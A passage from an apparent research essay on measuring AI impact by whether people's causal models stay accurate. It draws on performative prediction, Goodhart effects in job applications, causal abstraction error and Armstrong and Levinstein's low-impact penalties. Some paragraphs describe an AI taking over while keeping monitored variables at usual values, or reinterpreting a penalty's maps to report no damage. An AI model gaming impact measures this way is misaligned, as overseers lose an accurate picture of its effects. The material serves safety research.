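Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. A manager who estimated releases from commits using the old ratio would overestimate them by a factor of about two, or about 13 if the estimate used lines of code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They also found that the number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

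The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show that any manager was misled. It also doesn't show that commits have become useless for comparing developers. A manager could correct for a change in the average ratio by estimating it again, but the ratio keeps changing. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. Autonomous agents can't release software themselves, and Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases.

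### Responses to the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships measured under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment has usually fallen when inflation rose. A government might try to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the relationship could disappear. Anyone who plans with a rule that depends on other people's expectations faces the same problem.

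Forecasts can have the same effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. In their modern example, a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. This happens because the service directs thousands of drivers. One driver who knows a quiet road can use it every day without making it busy.

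Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this into a mathematical theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add a quarter of a point to actual defaults. The bank starts by predicting 15%, and 18.75% default. It updates its prediction to 18.75%, and about 19.7% default. The prediction and the default rate eventually settle at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best available model for the data its own use produces. The bank's records now support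 its forecast, although a quarter of the defaults happened only because of the higher rates.

Repeated updating does not always settle down. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of defaults, every update would push the prediction further up. Perdomo and colleagues prove that updating converges under the condition

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, β is how strongly a shift in the data affects training, and γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. In plain terms, the world must not respond too strongly to the model.

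Bacteria, like people, can change in response to a rule. For years, doctors could rely on penicillin to reduce staph infections. But "staph" included both resistant and nonresistant bacteria, and resistant strains became more common once companies mass-produced the drug. Kummerfeld and Danks use this case to show how a rule can fail when it groups different things together and their proportions change.

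Using a model can also make it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who found that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing financial options, "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which fits a model to the world, and steering, which moves the world toward what the model predicts. Steering resembles James Scott's account of states reshaping forests and cities to suit their records. An AI that acts on a common rule at large scale could therefore make the rule fail or entrench it.

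### Measures as targets

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A measure often works because the easiest way to raise it is normally to increase the thing it stands for, but AI can provide an easier way.

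The best-measured example is the job application. A letter that engages with the details of a job takes time to write, so employers used to be able to treat it as a sign that the applicant was willing to make an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether this was still true on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid for a short job. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well each one fitted the job.

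Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, proposals scored 5.16 on average. A proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. Employers had good reason to value better proposals, because among the workers they hired, each extra point was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Better proposals also took longer to write, although the average proposal took only a minute and a half.

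In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. In the last four months of the data, proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average. The value of a better proposal to employers had fallen to $14.85, and scores no longer predicted how the job would turn out. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted the outcome, but employers can't see how long a worker spent. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took more time tended to score lower.

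Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences. This failure is worse than the one with commits, because a new conversion factor can't fix a measure that no longer tracks what it was used to estimate.

Other changes on the platform may have contributed, since the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63. But experiments elsewhere suggest a similar effect. Columbia Business School reports that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without getting them more interviews.

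Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates from a model fitted to the earlier data, not counts of actual hires.

### An economy too complex to follow

The employers' rule on Freelancer.com failed because so many workers used the AI tool, even though each use only helped one worker apply for one job. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worries about the same pattern across society. He argues that even if every AI faithfully serves its own user, the combined result could be a world much harder to understand than today's, unless people work hard to keep it simple and legible. People could lose track of important international developments and become unable to hold the economy accountable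 for keeping them alive and well. Critch thinks problems like this are more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than individual systems that are misaligned with their users.

One reply to Critch is that well-aligned AIs would also look after their users' interest in understanding society. Critch would rather build systems that are transparent and visibly fair from the start than rely on AIs to work out later that their users would have wanted this.

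Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has described a similar future, in which increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and grow more complex, and people understand less and less of what is happening. They have to rely on AI to achieve anything, and so give up the ability to choose their own direction. Christiano raised this as a doubt about impact measures, asking in what sense such a future involves more impact than the changes people want from AI.

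The predictability criterion offers a partial answer, because in Christiano's scenario people's working models keep failing. But an AI that quickly cured diseases and made goods cheaper would also break many working models. The criterion would have to distinguish the failure of a model that people can soon replace from a lasting loss of their ability to plan.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds a reason why the loss might last. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces both, people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. Some familiar rules would fail as this happened, such as the rule that a strike puts pressure on an employer, which holds only if the employer needs the workers.

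These arguments are about the future. The measured cases are far smaller, but they show that an AI tool can make a rule unreliable without anyone intending it.

### Rebuilding the models

People have often replaced models that stopped working. Biologists now include rapid evolution in models where it might matter, and economists have developed methods for detecting "structural breaks", where the relationships between variables change. In the general procedure Kummerfeld and Danks describe, someone notices a cluster of results that the old model can't explain, decides whether to re-estimate the model or add something it left out, and then learns the new version from suitable data.

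Employers on Freelancer.com adapted quickly. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. The data ran from three months before the platform introduced its writing tool to five months after. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, starting within the first month. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform. The link between a worker's reputation score and a reply grew 22% stronger. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project did not noticeably change, and neither did wages.

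This is good evidence that a market can survive the loss of a useful rule, but it doesn't show that employers found an equally good replacement, since a completed job may still have been done poorly. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, reputation and the other visible characteristics of workers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation may also favor established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues point out that the platform displays past reviews prominently, while college admissions offices and employers hiring first-time job seekers may have little other information.

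Theory gives some further grounds for optimism. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches a performatively stable model however the world responds to predictions. The methods only have to do about as well, on average over time, as the best single model in hindsight. But the proof assumes that the way the world responds stays fixed, and a series of increasingly capable AIs could keep changing it. A stable model can also be a poor one if the learner has no better one available.

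The speed of change may therefore matter more than the size of any one change. Kummerfeld and Danks assume that large changes are rare, because nobody can learn a relationship that changes again before there is enough data to estimate it. They also prove that, within a wide class of statistical methods, a method that limits its errors when the world changes can't also be sure of converging on the right answer when the world stays the same.

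Detection can be slow even when the change is large. In the mid-1980s the US economy became much more stable, and according to Kummerfeld and Danks the shift went unnoticed for over a decade. The fishery scientists did have a warning, since two surveys had found far fewer cod than the catch data implied. They didn't know how to reconcile the figures, so they took the average, which was still much too high.

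## When a simple causal model is accurate

The fishery scientists had only two surveys to check their simple model against. The theory of causal abstraction covers an easier case, in which someone also has a detailed model of the same system and can compare the two models directly. The theory defines when the simple model is accurate and provides a numerical measure of how far it falls short, both of which the predictability criterion needs.

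### Two tanks and a tap

In an invented example, a house has two water tanks, A and B, which each hold 0, 1 or 2 units and feed a single tap. The residents track only the total, which they read off a gauge, and assume the tap runs if the total is at least 1. The pipe from tank B has a valve that is normally open, and the residents don't think about it.

A structural causal model describes such a system with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Here they are U_A and U_B, the amounts of water that someone has poured into each tank. All other variables are endogenous, and each has one equation that determines its value:

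A = U_A

B = U_B

V = 1

R = 1 if A + V × B ≥ 1, otherwise 0

V is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed. R is 1 when the tap runs. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and this model has nine contexts, from both tanks empty to both full.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone, so intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees that the tap is dry can conclude that the tanks are empty. But someone who plugs the tap with a cork has replaced the equation for R with R = 0, and the tanks may well be full.

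The household's coarse model has only two variables, the total T and the tap R, and one rule:

R = 1 if T ≥ 1, otherwise 0

The abstraction map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one. It adds the amounts in the two tanks, keeps the value of the tap and drops the valve. A single unit therefore becomes "total 1" whether it is in A or B.

### The consistency test

The first section introduced the test as a comparison of two routes. As an equation, it is:

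τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

M_L is the detailed, low-level model and M_H is the simple, high-level one. On the left, the detailed model computes the result of intervention i in context u, and τ summarizes that result. On the right, ω translates the intervention into coarse terms, τ_U does the same for the context, and the simple model then predicts the result. The simple model is accurate if the two sides agree for every context and every intervention that matters.

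Suppose someone empties tank A and puts one unit in tank B. In the detailed model, 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the tap runs, and the summary is "total 1, tap running". The other route first simplifies the intervention to "set the total to 1", and the household's rule then predicts a running tap. The two routes also agree for the other eight ways of filling the tanks, so the household's model is exactly accurate even though it leaves out most of the plumbing.

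Now an AI that manages the plumbing closes the valve, which anyone could reopen in one step. V is 0, and the tap draws only from tank A.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | dry, as predicted | dry, rule predicts water | dry, rule predicts water |
| A = 1 | runs, as predicted | runs, as predicted | runs, as predicted |
| A = 2 | runs, as predicted | runs, as predicted | runs, as predicted |

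The rule now fails in two of the nine states. The AI hasn't moved any water between the tanks, and the gauge still shows the right total.

### From exact transformations to abstractions

Whether a model passes depends on who chooses τ and ω and on which contexts and interventions count. If these choices are too loosely constrained, absurd models pass. Researchers have tightened the definition in several steps, mostly in response to such examples.

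They started from the exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. It assigns probabilities to the contexts and requires both routes to give the same probability distribution over coarse outcomes after every allowed intervention. The modeler chooses τ and ω separately, and ω only has to reach every allowed coarse intervention and preserve the order of interventions, so that adding to a detailed intervention never removes part of the corresponding coarse one.

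*Abstracting Causal Models* shows that a convenient choice of probabilities can make unrelated models pass. Any two models can be restricted to a single context each, which occurs with certainty, and to no intervention except doing nothing. Each model then reaches only one state. If τ maps every state of the first model to the one state that the second reaches, the test is satisfied, and a similar map works in the other direction. In the house, if both tanks were always full and nobody touched them, the household could believe that the tap runs only when the total is even, and this rule would pass.

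Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which has to work for every probability distribution over the detailed contexts. This removes the first problem but leaves another, which they show with an example that uses two abstract variables. Here a switch and a lamp take their place. In one model the switch controls the lamp, while in the other neither affects the other. Suppose the first model only allows interventions that set the switch, and the second only allows interventions that directly set both the switch and the lamp to the same position. If ω pairs "turn the switch on" with "turn both on", each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether the switch controls the lamp.

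The remedy is to derive ω from τ. A detailed intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others free, so it is compatible with a set of detailed states, which τ maps to a set of coarse states. If some coarse intervention is compatible with exactly that set, it is the translation. Otherwise, the detailed intervention has no translation. Putting nothing in A and one unit in B translates to "set the total to 1". Putting one unit in A without touching B has no translation, because the total could be 1, 2 or 3. In a model of an election that tracks only how many votes each group of voters casts, setting every vote in a group has a translation, but changing one person's vote does not.

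Another loophole was to give the simple model a master switch that the detailed model lacks. When the switch is on, everything works as in the detailed model, and when it is off, anything may happen. If τ always sets the switch to "on", the simple model passes, although it contains more than the model it was meant to simplify. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring τ to be surjective, which means that every coarse state must correspond to at least one detailed state.

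The result is their definition of a τ-abstraction:

- τ is surjective.
- Some surjective map τ_U between contexts makes the two routes agree for every context and every allowed intervention.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed detailed ones.

Under strong τ-abstraction, the modeler can no longer choose which interventions to allow. Every possible coarse intervention must have a detailed counterpart, and every detailed intervention that has a translation must pass the test. No counterexample made this change necessary. It gives a cleaner relation between two models, but Beckers and Halpern show that it can be too strict. In one of their examples, the detailed model describes an object by its speed, height and mass, and the coarse model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass still allows any combination of energies,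 since speed and height can vary, so it translates into doing nothing. Yet changing the mass while the speed and height stay the same does change the energies. The coarse model therefore fails the strong test, but it works for someone who sets all three quantities at once.

Some coarse interventions may not make sense. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives the example of changing the temperature of a gas that follows the ideal gas law while holding its pressure and volume constant.

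The valve in the house causes the same problem as the mass. Setting the valve fixes neither the total nor the tap, so it translates into doing nothing in the household's model, but closing it can stop the water. The model therefore fails the strong test even while the valve is open, because someone could close it. Almost any model that people plan with would fail for a similar reason. The ordinary τ-abstraction suits the predictability criterion better. If the allowed interventions are the ones the household uses, such as filling the tanks, the household's model passes while the valve is open and fails once the AI closes it.

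Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, say there is no consensus on which of the many related definitions suits which situation, but they show that several share a consistency equation like the one above.

### One instruction with two meanings

After the AI closes the valve, "set the total to 1" has two meanings with different results. A unit of water in tank A makes the tap run, and a unit in tank B doesn't.

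Xia and Bareinboim call the property that the house has lost the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same effects, described coarsely. If F stands for the detailed equations, the condition is that whenever τ(v₁) = τ(v₂),

τ(F(v₁, u)) = τ(F(v₂, u)) for every context u

Nutritionists break this condition if they add HDL and LDL cholesterol together into one variable, total cholesterol. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type went up.

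The condition involves the detailed system and the map but not the household's rule. If it fails, no rule that makes definite predictions from the total can be right. Such a rule must predict either water or no water at a total of 1, and one of the two ways of reaching that total will contradict it. The old rule is still as good as any other rule about totals, because they all fail in at least two of the nine states. The household therefore can't repair its model by adjusting the rule and has to start tracking tank A.

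Suppose instead that the AI had left the valve open but raised the tap, so that water flows only if the total is at least 2. The old rule would again fail in two of the nine states, this time the two with a total of 1. But the abstract invariance condition would still hold, and the household would need to change only one number in its rule. The commits and job proposals in the previous section differed in a similar way.

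Xia and Bareinboim want researchers to be able to use a coarse model even where the condition fails, since anyone who compresses a large data set is likely to violate it. In their "projected abstractions", a coarse intervention represents a random choice among detailed ones. In their example, a data scientist sorts insurance plans into cheap and expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. If both plans are equally common, a customer with "a cheap plan" has a 50% chance of approval. But one company mostly sells the cheap plan with the higher approval rate, and the chance is 74% for its customers and 26% for its competitor's.

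The household could adopt a rule of this kind. If people are equally likely to fill either tank, the tap runs half the time when the total is 1. This is correct but much less useful to someone who wants to take a shower. A criterion based only on whether people's probabilities are right would not count this loss of usefulness.

The household might also keep its old rule by changing what counts as setting the total. If someone fills tank B and finds the tap dry, the others can reply that this wasn't really setting the total, which requires filling tank A. If they always respond this way, nothing can prove the rule wrong.

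*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this problem is general. It begins with a dialogue about two correlated quantities. Sofia is sure which one is the cause, and predicts that setting the effect to 5 will leave the cause unchanged. Omar does something that sets the effect to 5, but the cause changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on both. He keeps trying until the cause stays the same, and she takes this as confirmation, even though she would have rejected any action that gave a different result.

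Under Sofia's reading of "intervention", every causal model that fits ordinary observations also passes every experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that several reasonable-sounding requirements for matching actions to interventions together lead to this circularity, so at least one of them must be dropped. In practice, scientists usually avoid it through unstated conventions about what counts as carrying out an intervention. Anyone who wants to measure what an AI has done to a model would have to state these conventions beforehand. In the house, pouring water into either tank has to count as carrying out an intervention.

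### How to measure the error

Few simple models pass the consistency test exactly. For example, Chalupka and colleagues used wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid to learn a coarse model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to what people call El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The model's predictions were useful but not perfect.

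*Approximate Causal Abstraction*, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses this case to introduce a measure of the remaining error. They take the distance d between the results of the two routes and look for the worst case:

error = max d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

The maximum is over all contexts and allowed interventions, using the τ_U that makes this maximum smallest. The error is 0 exactly when the simple model is a τ-abstraction. The user chooses the distance to reflect what matters to them, and can give no weight to a variable they don't care about. In the house example, the natural distance is 0 if the rule predicts the tap correctly and 1 if it doesn't.

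The worst-case error can be misleading because it may come from an unlikely way of carrying out an intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to make one corner very hot and leave the rest cold so that the average is 70°F. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern therefore also define an "intervention distribution", which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. A heater with a fan, for example, will probably warm the room evenly. They average the error over these possibilities for each coarse intervention, then take the largest average. Other researchers use averages throughout.

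The choice matters even in the house. The table gives the old rule's error after each of the AI's two possible actions, if all cases within each average are weighted equally.

| Measure of error | Valve closed | Tap raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the nine states | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Average for each total, then the worst total | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average for each total, then the average of the five totals | 1/6 | 1/5 |

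The worst-case error is 1 if even one state goes wrong, so it can't distinguish a rule that fails occasionally from one that always fails. The average error of 2/9 is more informative. But every measure in the table rates raising the tap as at least as bad as closing the valve, although the household could adapt to a raised tap far more easily. Abstraction error measures how wrong people's current model is, but not how hard it would be to replace.

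The error also depends on people's habits. If the household almost always fills tank A first, the closed valve causes almost no errors. If it almost always fills B first, the rule usually fails at totals of 1 and 2, and the average error over the five totals rises to about 2/5. An evaluator who assumed all states were equally likely would misjudge the error in both cases.

### Tests on systems with known answers

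A measure of error should give low scores to good models and high scores to bad ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, from July 2026, tested whether more than thirty measures do this. The researchers built ten simulated systems, each with a simple model known to be correct. In one, 128 gas particles bounce around, and the simple model is a gas law. Others include a population of individual predators and prey, a small neural network that ranks numbers, and the MOS 6502 computer processor. The researchers also made broken versions of each, for example with a wrong equation or added noise. They wanted a measure to give the correct versions a score of at most 0.10 and the broken ones at least 0.15.

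Many of the measures were unreliable because they compare only what the two models produce under ordinary conditions. In one of six controlled experiments, the detailed system has m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the wrong simple model has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so watching x and z can't distinguish them. But if someone sets m to 6, z is 9 in the detailed system, while the wrong model predicts 7. The error therefore matters to a person who plans to change m, but not to one who only watches x and z.

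Only the measures based on interventions detected the fault in all six controlled experiments. The researchers' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages the gap between the two routes over randomly chosen interventions. It has two versions, which correspond to the averages in the second and fourth rows of the table above.

Two of the six faults showed up only in an additional "faithfulness" test, which randomly changes the variables the simple model leaves out. In one, an output normally copies its input, but a hidden backup path switches the output on whenever two ignored variables differ. The simple model shows no errors unless those variables are changed. The evidence for this test comes mainly from small constructed cases, because most of the ten larger systems had no left-out variables to change.

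The valve in the house is one of these left-out variables. If the test always set it at random, with equal chances of open and closed, the household's rule would have an average error of 1/9 both before and after the AI acted, because the test would override whatever the AI had done to the valve. Faithfulness testing makes sense for a scientist who claims that the left-out parts have no influence, but an evaluator who wants to know what the AI changed has to leave the valve as the AI left it.

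For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell a good model from a bad one almost every time, though the gas needed more. In the house, 12 random ways of filling the tanks would reveal the closed valve with 95% probability. Rare faults take longer. One wrong model of the number-ranking network failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest, which happens in one out of ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting this fault with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions, regardless of the network's size. At that rate, a fault that appears in one situation out of a thousand would take a few thousand trials to find.

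In the gas simulation, the error grows as the gas leaves the conditions each law was built for, as one would want. At a low density of 0.05, in the simulation's own units, the ideal gas law predicted the pressure with an error of 0.023, and the van der Waals equation with an error of 0.014. As the density rose, the ideal gas law got steadily worse, while the van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 for considerably longer. Above a density of 0.45, both had errors close to 1. Cooling the gas until the particles clumped together also made both laws fail, with errors of about 0.8.

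A simple model can also summarize another simple model. A household's model might summarize a plumber's, which summarizes the physics of the pipes. If the interventions at the three levels match up properly, the household model's error relative to the physics is at most the sum of the errors introduced by the two simplifications.

The Causal Abstraction Error takes the map τ as given, and the researchers warn that someone could contrive a map to make a bad model pass. An evaluator could easily do this in the house by redefining "the total" as the amount in tank A. The rule would then hold in all nine states again, even with the valve closed. But the people in the house would still read the total off the same gauge, and the tap would still surprise them, so an evaluator has to use their map to measure harm to their model.

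A bigger limitation is that the researchers could rerun the detailed model as often as they liked. Nobody has a detailed causal model of a city or an economy, and Xia and Bareinboim note that the true model is rarely available. Outside a simulation, an evaluator would have to estimate the error from limited data.

### When outside conditions shift

Few simple models hold in every state, but while the valve was open, the household's rule held in all nine, so its accuracy didn't depend on how often each one occurred.

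Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for abstractions that stay accurate when outside conditions shift. They call the probability distribution of a model's exogenous variables an "environment". An exact transformation has to work in one environment, while a uniform transformation has to work in all of them, and a uniform one is usually too much to learn from data. Felekis and colleagues instead consider every environment within a distance ε of the one in the data, where distance is roughly how far the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They then search for the map τ with the smallest worst-case error across these environments. When ε is 0, the result approximates an exact transformation, and as ε grows, it approaches a uniform one.

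Tests of the method used real data from battery manufacturing and images of colored handwritten digits. The errors below are for test data with random noise added to every sample. The two columns use different scales, so errors can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Batteries | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Robust map, ε set by a formula | 297 | 215 |
| Robust map, best ε of those tried | 268 | 48 |
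| Same method with ε = 0 | 320 | 22,201 |
| Best of the other methods | 357 | 471 |

The advantage is large for the digits, but for the batteries it is small compared with the variation between test results, which was around 150 in either direction. In two simulations with linear equations, the robust map did slightly worse than the version with ε at 0 when nothing shifted, but did better as the share of noisy data grew. In a nonlinear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the robust map was better even without a shift.

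An AI that closes a valve causes a different kind of change, because it changes one of the equations. While the valve was open, the household's model was right however the water was distributed between the tanks, so it was already as robust as possible in the sense of Felekis and colleagues. The model failed because the equation changed, and the environment now only determines how often the household notices. If tank B is always empty, the rule never fails, and if tank A is always empty, it fails whenever there is any water.

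Felekis and colleagues also tested their maps on systems with altered equations, and found that robustness to shifts in the environment helped there too. In those tests, however, the same variables still influenced one another, but the relationships were nonlinear instead of linear. Closing the valve, by contrast, removes tank B's influence on the tap.

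## From model error to a penalty on the AI

Abstraction error measures how badly a simple model predicts, whatever the cause. The household's rule about its water tanks might fail because an AI closed a valve or because a pipe rusted through. A penalty has to isolate the AI's share of the error and combine the errors of many people's models into one number. The closest published precursor to such a penalty is Armstrong and Levinstein's use of a coarse description of the world, which protects the values of broad variables but not the rules that connect them.

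### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein call their approach "twenty billion questions". The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any full list of values for the variables. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions, if not billions, of variables. With only a few, the AI could take over the world while keeping those few at their usual values. Each added variable is another constraint the AI has to satisfy, and the number of distinguishable worlds grows exponentially with the number of variables. Three hundred yes-or-no variables distinguish about 10^90 worlds, more than there are particles in the observable universe.

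The penalty has to work before the AI controls the world, because afterwards the AI could set all the variables to whatever it liked.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. The definitions can be crude. "The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" could just mean the signal on a certain wire, even though that wire would carry only noise in a world without the exchange. But designers have to leave out variables tied too closely to the AI. For example, the AI's own electricity use would change as soon as it was switched on, but that change would probably be too small to notice in the whole county's electricity use.

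Chaotic effects, such as a breakfast changing the result of an election, add little to the penalty because the AI can't predict them. This helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones, but it also means that an AI that predicts poorly gets a lower penalty for the same harm.

Taking the maximum can make a large effect look tiny, and the problem gets worse with more variables. Suppose 100 variables behave like independent coin tosses, and the AI fixes one of them. With the AI off, each full list of values has a probability of 2^−100. With the AI on, half the lists are twice as likely and the rest are impossible, so the largest difference is only 2^−100. Adding up the differences over all lists and halving the total gives 1/2. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and a softer version seems necessary when there are many unpredictable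 variables.

### Informative and detectable AIs

Two of their other penalties depend on how informative it is to learn that the AI was switched on. The first uses a large set of utility functions, chosen to cover everything people might care about, and a large set of facts about the world:

R = max |E(u′ | S, on) − E(u′ | S, off)|

Here u′ is any of the utility functions and S is any selection of the facts. If the AI has little impact, knowing whether it is on hardly changes the expected value of any u′.

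The second penalty is based on how easily the AI's effects can be detected. If no record shows whether a certain person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Similarly, one can imagine an ideal reasoner trying to tell whether the AI was launched from a random sample of data about the world fifty years after the launch date. An AI that reorganized the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would make one hypothesis ten times as likely as the other. For an AI with little impact, the reasoner might need nearly all the data. Armstrong and Levinstein set R equal to the share of data needed. R is larger for a less noticeable AI, so it would have to be inverted to serve as a penalty.

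All these penalties also count effects that people want, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest some ways to avoid this. One is to compare only worlds in which the same good result occurs. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, the stock is chosen at random. The penalty compares only worlds in which the owners later announce that the advice was good. The AI can pick the best stock without a penalty for the resulting wealth, since a lucky random choice would have had the same result.

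Another way is to split a task between two AIs. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only worlds in which the other is off and the laser misses, so each can supply its coordinate while having a low impact by its own measure. The method fails if the AIs can tell that they are both on.

### The bridge and the valve

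Suppose an AI builds a bridge where there used to be only a ferry. Traffic counts, ferry income and house prices all change in ways that anyone could foresee, so the bridge has a large impact on the list of values. But people's rules may all still hold, so people only have to put new values into them. Shorter routes still take less time, and houses with good connections still cost more.

Closing the valve in the house can have the opposite result. If both tanks are full, the gauge shows the same total and the tap still runs. A list of current values may therefore show no change, although the household's rule will fail as soon as tank A is empty. To detect the damage, the list would have to include answers to what-if questions, such as whether the tap would run if only tank B had water.

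### Rewarding familiar situations

Armstrong later suggested a reward that accounts for the connections between variables. His models include a probability distribution Q, which gives the probability of each situation under the model. The "feature-preserving" reward for a situation e is log Q(e). With natural logarithms, a one-in-ten situation gets −2.3, and a one-in-a-million situation gets −13.8.

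The reward is meant to account for features that never vary in the training examples. An AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots, because nothing in its examples showed that being human mattered. A model based on those examples would assign a very low probability to a world of robots, so the reward would also be very low.

Armstrong thinks this reward is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If the date is one of the features, every situation after the training period is unfamiliar. People who differ from everyone in the training examples would also count against the AI. He suggests adding more varied examples or letting chosen features vary freely, but warns that each new freedom creates more ways for things to go wrong.

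The way he combines this reward with the task creates another problem. He multiplies log Q by the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the AI achieves. When the AI achieves the highest reward, the gap is zero, so the AI gets no penalty even if the world is very strange.

For the household, log Q has two parts:

log Q(total, tap) = log Q(total) + log Q(tap | total)

If heavy rain fills the tanks to an unusual level, only the first part falls, and the rule still works. If the AI closes the valve, the second part falls whenever the tap is unexpectedly dry. Armstrong's reward penalizes both drops. The predictability criterion keeps only something like the second part. It also uses the household's own model and tests what happens when people act on it.

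### A formula for the criterion

The following formula is a construction from published parts, and no published source appears to propose it:

Penalty = Σ w_j × max(E_j(AI) − E_j(baseline), 0)

Each j is one human model, and w_j is its weight. E_j(AI) is the model's abstraction error in the world resulting from the AI's policy, and E_j(baseline) is its error in the baseline world. The penalty replaces R in Armstrong and Levinstein's general formula, U = u − μR.

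The error itself can follow Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, who average over interventions:

E = average of D(τ(what happens after i), what the model predicts after ω(i))

D is a distance between two probability distributions over coarse results, and the average is over interventions i, each weighted by how much it matters. If all nine ways of filling the house's tanks are weighted equally, the rule's error is 0 under the baseline and 2/9 after the AI closes the valve, so the penalty is 2/9 of the household's weight. If the pipe would have rusted through anyway and caused the same failures, the penalty is zero.

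The human model and both maps have to be the same in the two worlds. Dyer and colleagues let a learning algorithm choose ω to minimize the error, which is sensible for building a good simple model. If a penalty allowed the same choice, an AI could reinterpret "set the total to 1" as "put one unit in tank A" and report no damage.

Because the penalty counts only increases in error, the AI can't offset damage to one person's model by improving someone else's. But increases and decreases can still cancel out within a single model. Suppose tank A also has a valve, and an old fault has shut it, so the rule fails in the two states where only A has water. The AI opens this valve and shuts the one on tank B, so the rule now fails in the two states where only B has water. The average error is 2/9 before and after, so the penalty is zero. If the formula counted increases in each state before averaging,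 the penalty would be 2/9. The stricter version makes sense if people have already learned to work around the old fault.

### Which interventions to test

Dyer and colleagues show with a simulated epidemic how much the choice of interventions matters. Their detailed model is a grid of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbors becomes infected with this probability:

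1 − (1 − α)^k

Infected people may recover, and recovered people may become susceptible again. A lockdown sets α to zero for a few steps. The simple models predict only how many people are in each of the three groups.

Dyer and colleagues fitted each simple model once to simulations with lockdowns and once to simulations without them. The table gives the average squared error, in the same units throughout.

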